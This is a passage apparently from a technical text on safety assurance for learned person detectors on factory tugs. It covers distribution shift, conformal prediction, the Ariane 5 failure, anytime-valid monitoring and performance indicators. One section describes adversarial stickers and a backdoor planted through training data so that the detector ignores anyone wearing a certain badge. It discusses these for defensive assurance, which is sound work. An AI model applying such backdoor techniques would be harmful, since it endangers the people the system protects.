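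Suppose the tug team has 200,000 labelled encounters from the old profile. The detector missed 9 people in 180,000 encounters by day and 10 in 20,000 at night. For an equal mix of day and night, each night encounter gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each daytime encounter a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. The weighted number of misses is

9 × 5/9 + 10 × 5 = 55

Dividing by 200,000 gives the correct rate of 27.5 in 100,000. The ten night misses account for about nine tenths of this estimate, so it is less precise than the original. If the team had no night encounters, weighting could not make up for the missing data.

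The estimate also needs a suitable confidence limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses the normal approximation to plan sample sizes, but this approximation doesn't give a valid limit when a test has no failures. In that case, the team should use the method of Bishop and Povyakalo.

Night and day are easy to weight because a clock distinguishes them. For a change in the images themselves, the team would need the ratio P′(x)/P(x) of each image's new probability to its old one, and nobody knows either probability. The team can train another model to estimate the ratio from old and new images, but that model's errors carry into the failure estimate. The estimated ratio is least reliable for images that were rare in the old data, which also have the largest weights.

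### What unlabelled images can't show

A team can collect thousands of camera images from a new factory in a day, but labelling them takes much longer. In general, the team cannot calculate the detector's new miss rate from old labelled images and new unlabelled ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs can be determined only with a further assumption that fixes how the correct labels depend on those inputs.

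Researchers commonly assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but a given input is as likely as before to have each label. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops statistical methods for label shift. Either assumption lets the team reweight its old results, but the two can lead to very different answers from the same recordings.

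Take a simplified detector that reports every tall shape as a person and every low shape as a pallet. In the old factory, a tenth of the images show a person and the rest show a pallet. Nine people in ten look tall and nine pallets in ten look low, so 18 percent of all shapes are tall. In the new factory, 50 percent of the shapes are tall:

| Assumption | What it implies in the new factory | Images with a missed person |
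|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 1 low shape in 82 is still a person | 0.6% |
| Label shift | Half of the images now show a person, and one person in ten still looks low | 5% |

More unlabelled images would confirm the 50 percent more precisely but would not show which row is right. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a related result for choosing a classifier, using two sets of data that differ only in how the new inputs should be labelled. No amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data is therefore enough to identify the right choice.

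Estimates that work well in practice still depend on such assumptions. Garg and colleagues set a threshold on the network's confidence so that the share of old inputs below it equals the known error rate. The share of new inputs below it is then the estimated new error rate. In their experiments, this method predicted accuracy two to four times better than earlier methods across several kinds of shift. However, the tug detector makes about one error in 10,000 encounters, so a handful of old misses would determine the threshold. If the old test had no misses, the estimate for the new factory would be little more than a check for unusually low confidence.

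Unlabelled images can show that something has changed, although Garg and colleagues note that even this is difficult. The team would then have to label a random sample from the new factory. With 300 encounters and no misses, it could claim a miss rate of at most 1 percent. A sample of that size would reveal a gross failure but would be far too small to show that the target still holds.

### Weighted conformal prediction

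In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a version of conformal prediction for covariate shift. Ordinary conformal prediction sets a threshold from labelled calibration cases and gives all their scores the same weight. The weighted version gives each calibration case i the weight wᵢ = P′(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ) and the new case the weight w = P′(x)/P(x). It then chooses the lowest threshold for which the calibration cases with scores at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight.

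The new case's own score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. A finite threshold therefore exists only if

w / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

With equal weights, 99.99 percent coverage requires 9,999 calibration cases. In the tug example, a night encounter has a weight of 5, and n calibration cases from the old profile have a total weight of about n, so the team needs about 50,000 cases. With fewer, the tug would have to treat every shape it sees at night as a person.

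The guarantee requires the true ratio. If the team estimates the new profile, the coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the estimated profile and the true one. An error of 0.001 could raise the permitted miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed, which the team can't confirm from the unlabelled images. It is useful when the team knows the ratio from a clock or a production schedule.

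### Software that had worked on Ariane 4

Conventional software can also fail when engineers move it to a new profile. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss through the following steps:

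1. A program that aligned the sensors before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 didn't need it.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to this velocity grew too large for the 16-bit number in which the program tried to store it.
3. The resulting error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran identical software.
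4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept it within range.

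The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that path. The large flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as proof that even a small change in operational profile can be catastrophic. The change produced values that could not occur on Ariane 4, though it may have seemed small to the engineers. For those values the ratio P′(x)/P(x) is unbounded, so even a million successful Ariane 4 flights would have put no upper limit on the failure probability.

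The accident also shows how a fixed rule can fail when one of its premises is false. The specification required the processor to stop after any detected error. That is reasonable for a random hardware fault, because the backup unit will probably still work. But this design error was present in both units, so the rule switched off two healthy computers. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates and that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the code. In its announcement *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch off the alignment program after lift-off and to stop errors from shutting down the processor.

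### How often a checkpoint's premises fail

The proof for the laser brake covers every possible output of the detector, so it needs no estimate of how often any image occurs. The night shift therefore doesn't affect the logic of the rule, but it may affect the premises, for example if cleaners wash the floors at night or cold weather makes the brakes respond more slowly.

Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, the braking program is perfect, and one of the physical premises fails for 2 percent of the people the detector misses. The collision probability is then 2 in 100,000. Now suppose the owner moves the tugs to a cold store, where ice makes the braking distance too long for 30 percent of the people the detector misses. The collision probability rises to 30 in 100,000, three times the target, although the detector and the program are the same.

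Engineers can't calculate the frequency of ice from the proof, and estimating it raises the same problems as for any other condition. If they have tested the detector and the brake together, the factor B also applies to the joint failures of the two. But moving the tug from a dry factory to a cold store may introduce ice where there was none, and then no finite B exists. Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice because of such uncertainties in the environment. This is true of an unconditional promise that the tug will never hit anybody, but not of the brake's conditional guarantee.

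Designers who plan for the worst condition sometimes don't need to know how often it occurs. With the 3 m/s speed limit and its 8-metre threshold, the owner no longer needs to know how often the floor is wet. Ice would still need its own braking measurements and probably a lower speed.

They can also check some premises while the tug is working. A short braking test at the start of each shift could detect worn tyres or a weak brake, and a temperature sensor could stop the tug from driving near freezing point. Neither would detect a fresh oil spill further down the aisle. The assurance case still has to include the chance of such a spill or an explanation of how the factory prevents it.

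### Deliberate attackers

The calculations so far assume that unusual inputs occur by chance. An attacker can search for inputs on which the detector fails and present only those. A test of 30,000 encounters with no failures is consistent with a detector that fails on 1 in 10,000, and the attacker needs just one such input. The failure probability under attack can therefore be 1, regardless of the confidence limit for ordinary use.

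The National Academies report describes how researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar changes to objects. It also cites RobustBench, which measures the accuracy of image classifiers when an attacker can make small changes to each image. The best accuracy was not much above 70 percent. Because so many attacks are known, Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a neural network alone is unlikely ever to be judged "possibly perfect", as a simple program sometimes can be.

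An attacker may also prepare the failure in advance through a backdoor attack, tampering with the network, for example through its training data, so that it fails when a chosen pattern appears. Suppose the tug detector ignores anybody who wears a certain badge. If nobody wears the badge during testing, the detector can pass every test. Daniels and Tudor describe similar hidden triggers in conventional software, which may work normally for years until somebody creates the right conditions. They point out that statistical modelling can't detect them.

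Counting past attacks does little to predict future ones, because attackers can repeat whatever worked. An assurance case should therefore state what an attacker can reach and change, and consider the worst that this access allows. Experts asked to attack the system can find weaknesses, but finding none doesn't establish a limit on what a better attacker could do.

The laser brake is a strong defence against a printed pattern, since the pattern doesn't change the measured distance. But an attacker could pour oil on the floor, shine a light into the laser or alter the braking program. An attacker who only wants to stop the tug could put a cardboard box in the aisle. Locks, access controls and protected software updates are therefore part of the evidence that the checkpoint's premises hold.

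### Detecting exit from the design domain

A system can avoid some unfamiliar conditions by refusing to work outside its operational design domain. For the tugs, a light meter could trigger a stop when an aisle becomes too dark. The extra risk from darkness is then

(share of encounters in the dark) × (chance that the meter misses the darkness) × (chance that the detector then misses the person)

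where the last two factors are conditional on the ones before them. Suppose the lights are out for 1 encounter in 2,000 and the detector misses half of the people it meets in the dark. Without the light meter, darkness alone causes 25 misses in 100,000 encounters. If the meter detects 99 percent of these cases in time, darkness causes only 0.25 in 100,000. The team still has to justify the 1 in 2,000, but the target could now tolerate a much larger share.

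This works well when an ordinary instrument can measure the boundary. A clock, a thermometer or a position sensor can enforce many conditions, but the sensor must be in the right place. A light meter on top of the tug could miss a dark area under a shelf. If the system needs a learned component to recognise fog or an unusual load, the calculation must include that component's failure rate, which may rise in the conditions the component is meant to detect.

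The input distribution can change while every input stays inside the design domain. According to the National Academies report, systems in open environments will encounter new kinds of objects even inside that domain. The night shift that tripled the tug detector's miss rate was also inside the domain, since the factory had always allowed night work. Only the share of night encounters had changed, and no single encounter was unusual.

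The owner could control that share by limiting night journeys to a tenth of the total in the program that assigns journeys to the tugs. This limit is a deterministic checkpoint on the profile. It keeps the night share of encounters at 10 percent only if the tugs meet as many people per journey at night as by day, so the team would have to check this from recordings and update the shares as conditions change.

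A domain check is possible only if somebody has defined the domain. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI systems have no defined design domain except in narrow applications. The tugs' owner can at least write down which floors, temperatures and light levels are acceptable, and stop the tugs when an instrument shows that one of these conditions is no longer met.

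## Keeping the claims valid after deployment

The detector's confidence limit describes the hypothetical factory at the time of the test, and the laser brake's threshold depends on measurements of the floors, tyres and processor from that time. All of these can change while the tugs are in service. The brake's physical assumptions are fairly easy to check, because a single measurement can contradict them. The miss rate is harder to check, because even a detector that meets its target sometimes misses somebody.

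### Checking the brake's premises

The braking threshold assumes that the tug can slow down at 2.5 m/s². If a tug manages only 2.2 m/s² in an emergency stop, the team knows without statistics that the premise is false on that stretch of floor. Every emergency stop therefore tests the premise without a separate trial. The tug can also record its top speed, the time between laser checks and the delay before the brakes respond. It can check the laser by measuring the distance to a fixed post at a known position.

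Recording the values, not just whether they passed, can give an early warning. If the braking deceleration falls from 3.1 to 2.7 m/s² over a month, the premise still holds but the tyres need attention. These records can't reveal objects that the laser doesn't detect, such as a newly installed glass door, so the team also has to repeat staged trials periodically.

### Why a daily confidence limit causes false alarms

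Suppose the owner calculates an ordinary 95 percent lower confidence limit on the miss probability every evening, and raises an alarm if the limit exceeds the target of 1 in 10,000. If the detector is exactly at the target, the chance of a false alarm on any one evening chosen in advance is at most 5 percent. But the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11 percent over ten years and 16 percent over thirty, and a false alarm would be certain if the fleet ran forever.

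Before release, the team could plan a few checks and divide the 5 percent among them, but monitoring in service has no planned end.

### An anytime-valid test

An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms however often the team looks at the results. The tug team can build one by comparing the target of 1 in 10,000 with a specific worse value, such as 1 in 1,000. The evidence against the target starts at 1. After each demand, the team multiplies it by the probability of the result at the worse value, divided by its probability at the target:

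- For a miss, the multiplier is 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10.
- For a success, it is 0.999 / 0.9999, or about 0.9991.

After k misses and s successes, the evidence is

E = 10ᵏ · 0.9991ˢ

If the detector is exactly at the target, the average multiplier is 0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991, which is 1, so the evidence stays at 1 on average. For a better detector, it shrinks on average. Suppose the evidence reaches 20 with probability q, and the team stops there. The average must then be at least 20q, but it can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the alarm sounds at 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5 percent, no matter how often or how long the team checks.

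One miss can't trigger the alarm. Two misses trigger it if the detector has had no more than about 1,790 successes since the test began, and three trigger it if there have been no more than about 4,340. If the detector's true miss rate is 1 person in 1,000 from the start, the alarm has a 53 percent chance of sounding within the first 1,790 demands and an 83 percent chance within 4,340. At 1,000 demands a year, that is 21 months and a little over four years.

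The test is much weaker against smaller changes. A detector that misses 1 person in 5,000, twice the permitted rate, has at most about a 20 percent chance of ever triggering the alarm. The team could use 1 in 5,000 as the worse value, but the alarm would then take more than 75 years on average to sound.

The test requires each demand to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a miss, given everything that happened before it. The demands don't have to be independent. A week in which electricians work on their knees could push the chance of a miss above this limit, even if the yearly average meets the target.

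### How a good record delays the alarm

Each success reduces the evidence, so a long run of successes makes the test slow to respond to a later change. After 10,000 demands without a miss, the evidence is about 1 in 8,100. If the detector then deteriorates, it must miss at least six times before the alarm triggers.

One remedy is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Two misses with no more than about 1,790 successes between them are then always enough to raise an alarm. However, a test that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm, so the 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds. The team can instead calculate the average time between false alarms, which is about 70 years for a tug detector exactly at the target. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed tests of this type with guaranteed lower bounds on that average, even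 when the exact form of the distributions is unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the chance of any false alarm, instead of the average frequency of false alarms, often makes a real change take longer to detect.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lifetime limit by dividing the initial evidence of 1 among several tests that start at different times. In the paper's example, the first test gets about 61 percent, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. If the tug team started a new test each year with these shares, then after ten clean years four misses in quick succession, instead of six, would trigger the alarm. But every test starts with less than the full amount, so the alarm needs slightly stronger evidence to catch early problems.

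### Monitoring a safety certificate

The same technique can check a mathematical safety argument while the system is running. Engineers can sometimes find a function of the system's state that is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current one, and use it as a certificate. For example, a barrier certificate of this type is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If it starts at 0.01, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 percent, again by Ville's inequality. But engineers check the certificate against a model or a sample of data, and the real system may behave differently.

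Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their monitor with a robot that climbs a hill. At each step, the robot either moves forward or slips back by the same distance, and the certificate requires it to slip no more than one time in four on average. The monitor scores each slip as 3/4 and each forward step as −1/4, and multiplies the evidence by 1 + (stake × score). With a stake of 20 percent, a slip multiplies the evidence by 1.15 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.95. If the robot slips exactly one time in four, the average multiplier is 1, and if it slips more often, the evidence grows.

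The monitor chooses each stake from earlier scores. One version gives all recent scores equal weight, and another gives more weight to scores from similar states. Giacobbe and colleagues changed several simulated control systems so that their certificates no longer held, and ran each one 50 times with a 5 percent limit on false alarms:

| Change | Detected with equal weights | Detected with similar states weighted | Median delay with similar states weighted (observations) |
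|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 16 | – |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

Weighting similar states helps when the certificate fails only in some states. With the slightly weakened controller, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet both versions failed to raise an alarm in most runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds.

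Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test barrier certificates fitted to data. With valid certificates and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, their adaptive monitor gave false alarms in at most 0.9 percent of runs from any starting state. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent from about 80 percent of starting states.

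They also tested the monitor on a learned controller for a robot arm, with faults such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. This reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180. There were no alarms in runs without faults. But Cao and colleagues had lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults moved it out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

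An alarm from such a monitor means the data contradict the certificate, not that an accident is about to happen. In another of their simulations, 47 percent of runs caused an alarm, although none became unsafe. The monitor restarts for each run, so its false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs to 5 percent, the team could allow each run 0.05 percent, but this would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000.

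### Misses that nobody labels

These monitors get a new measurement at every step, but the tug team gets a result only when a tug meets a person and someone judges whether the detector reported that person. If the detector misses a person who then steps aside, its log shows an empty aisle.

The laser brake reveals some of these misses. When it stops the tug for something the detector didn't report, an analyst can check the recording for a person. But in the steam example, the checkpoint failed for 81 percent of the people the detector missed. If the team learned of misses only from the brake, a detector that missed 1 person in 1,000 would appear to miss only about 1 in 5,300. The anytime-valid test would then probably never raise an alarm.

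To estimate all the misses, analysts have to search recordings that neither sensor selected. Suppose the fleet drives 10,000 hours a year and analysts watch a random tenth of the recordings. They will see about 100 encounters a year, so labeling 1,790 will take about 18 years.

### Safety performance indicators

Since misses are rare and hard to find, the owner also needs evidence from more frequent events. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often gets closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case may be wrong.

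Near misses are leading indicators, which warn of possible harm, while accident counts are lagging indicators, which show how well the system has done so far. The UL 4600 standard has extensive requirements for such indicators.

A useful indicator for the tugs would be the number of times the laser brake stops for a person the detector missed. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the brake stops in time for 90 percent of those people. The owner should expect about nine such stops for every collision. If the detector becomes ten times worse, the fleet will have about nine stops and one collision a year. If three stops in a quarter trigger a warning, the owner has a 39 percent chance of getting one in the first quarter after the decline. If the detector hasn't changed, the chance of a false warning is about 0.2 percent per quarter.

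Fewer stops may mean that the laser is no longer detecting people. Retraining can also change the share of misses that the brake catches. The owner should also count the times a tug stops with less than half a metre to spare, and regularly test the brake with a dummy.

### Separate estimates for each situation

A fleet-wide average can hide a problem that occurs only in some conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a Bayesian estimate of the failure probability for each. If the system estimates an 80 percent probability of rain when a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for the rainy situation and 0.2 to the count for the dry one. It then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

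In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the known failure rates. Herd and colleagues also applied the method to a detector's results on labelled road images:

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
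| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, so the method also gives it a high uncertainty. An engineer could collect more foggy images or keep the system out of fog until more are collected.

The method is better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a strict target holds. In the experiments, each estimate starts as if there had been one success and one failure, so even if the tugs met 1,250 people in each of eight situations and missed nobody, the estimated failure probability would still be about 1 in 1,250. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method weights old and new results equally, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the system often misidentifies the situation, the estimates for each situation drift towards the overall average.

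### What a new version can inherit

Developers who retrain the detector would like to keep some credit for its predecessor's record. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), engineers often reuse either all of the earlier evidence or none of it. For an autonomous vehicle that moves to a different but related operating environment, the paper gives the earlier failure-free operation a partial weight and combines it with new evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. As a rough illustration, 30,000 clean tug demands would count as 6,000 at a weight of 20 percent. Somebody has to justify the weight, because the old record can't show how similar the new conditions are.

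Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the old tug detector met its target and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse can be at least 85 percent sure that the new one meets it. But the 90 percent is hard to justify, because training the detector on more examples of crouching people might make it miss people carrying ladders.

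When the detector changes, the team can more safely reuse the old recordings than the old results. If it has set aside 29,956 labelled encounters, it can run the new detector on all of them within days. This works as long as the encounters still represent the factory and the team corrects for testing several versions on them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems with learned components, lists changes that can affect both what a system can do and how much risk it poses, including changes in hardware, software, calibration, communication, human behaviour and the task itself. For the tugs, the consequences might be:

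| Change | Detector's limit | Laser brake's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Run a new test, on old recordings if suitable | The rule still holds, but measure again how many misses the brake catches |
| Lower confidence threshold for reporting a person | Still valid | Still valid |
| New camera or lens | Make new recordings and run a new test | Still valid |
| New shift or layout | Reweight the old results or run a new test | Check floors, corners and objects the laser might not detect |
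| New tyres or heavier carts | Check whether a longer stopping distance gives the detector less time | Measure the braking and recalculate the threshold |
| New processor | Check that the outputs are the same and on time | Measure the delays again |

The lower confidence threshold is unusual because the detector still reports everyone it reported before. Its misses therefore can't increase, but the team has to measure the false alarms again.

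### What to record and who must act

For each encounter, the tug should record the software version and settings, the camera images, the laser readings, the outputs of the detector and brake, and the operating conditions. All the recordings need the same clock so that analysts can reconstruct the order of events. Salako and Muhammad cite a large US trial of connected vehicles that continuously recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, with synchronised video. Analysts later added details such as lighting and weather. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may be a critical function, because investigators need the records after a failure.

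Someone also has to respond to alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. In commercial aviation, airlines and manufacturers promptly report incidents, and investigators examine them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

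The factory's assurance case could give this authority to a safety manager who doesn't answer to the production manager. It should specify the response to each alarm before the tugs enter service:

- If a tug brakes too weakly, the manager takes it out of service immediately and checks the floor before other tugs use it.
- If the detector misses somebody, an analyst reviews the recording the same day.
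- If the evidence in the anytime-valid test reaches 20, the manager stops the fleet, or limits it to a speed at which the laser brake alone gives enough protection.

The statistical alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be the detector, a change in the factory or wrong labels. The team has to investigate all three before the fleet returns to normal operation. If it finds no cause, it shouldn't simply reset the evidence to 1 and continue, because a new test with the same threshold would add another 5 percent chance of a false alarm.
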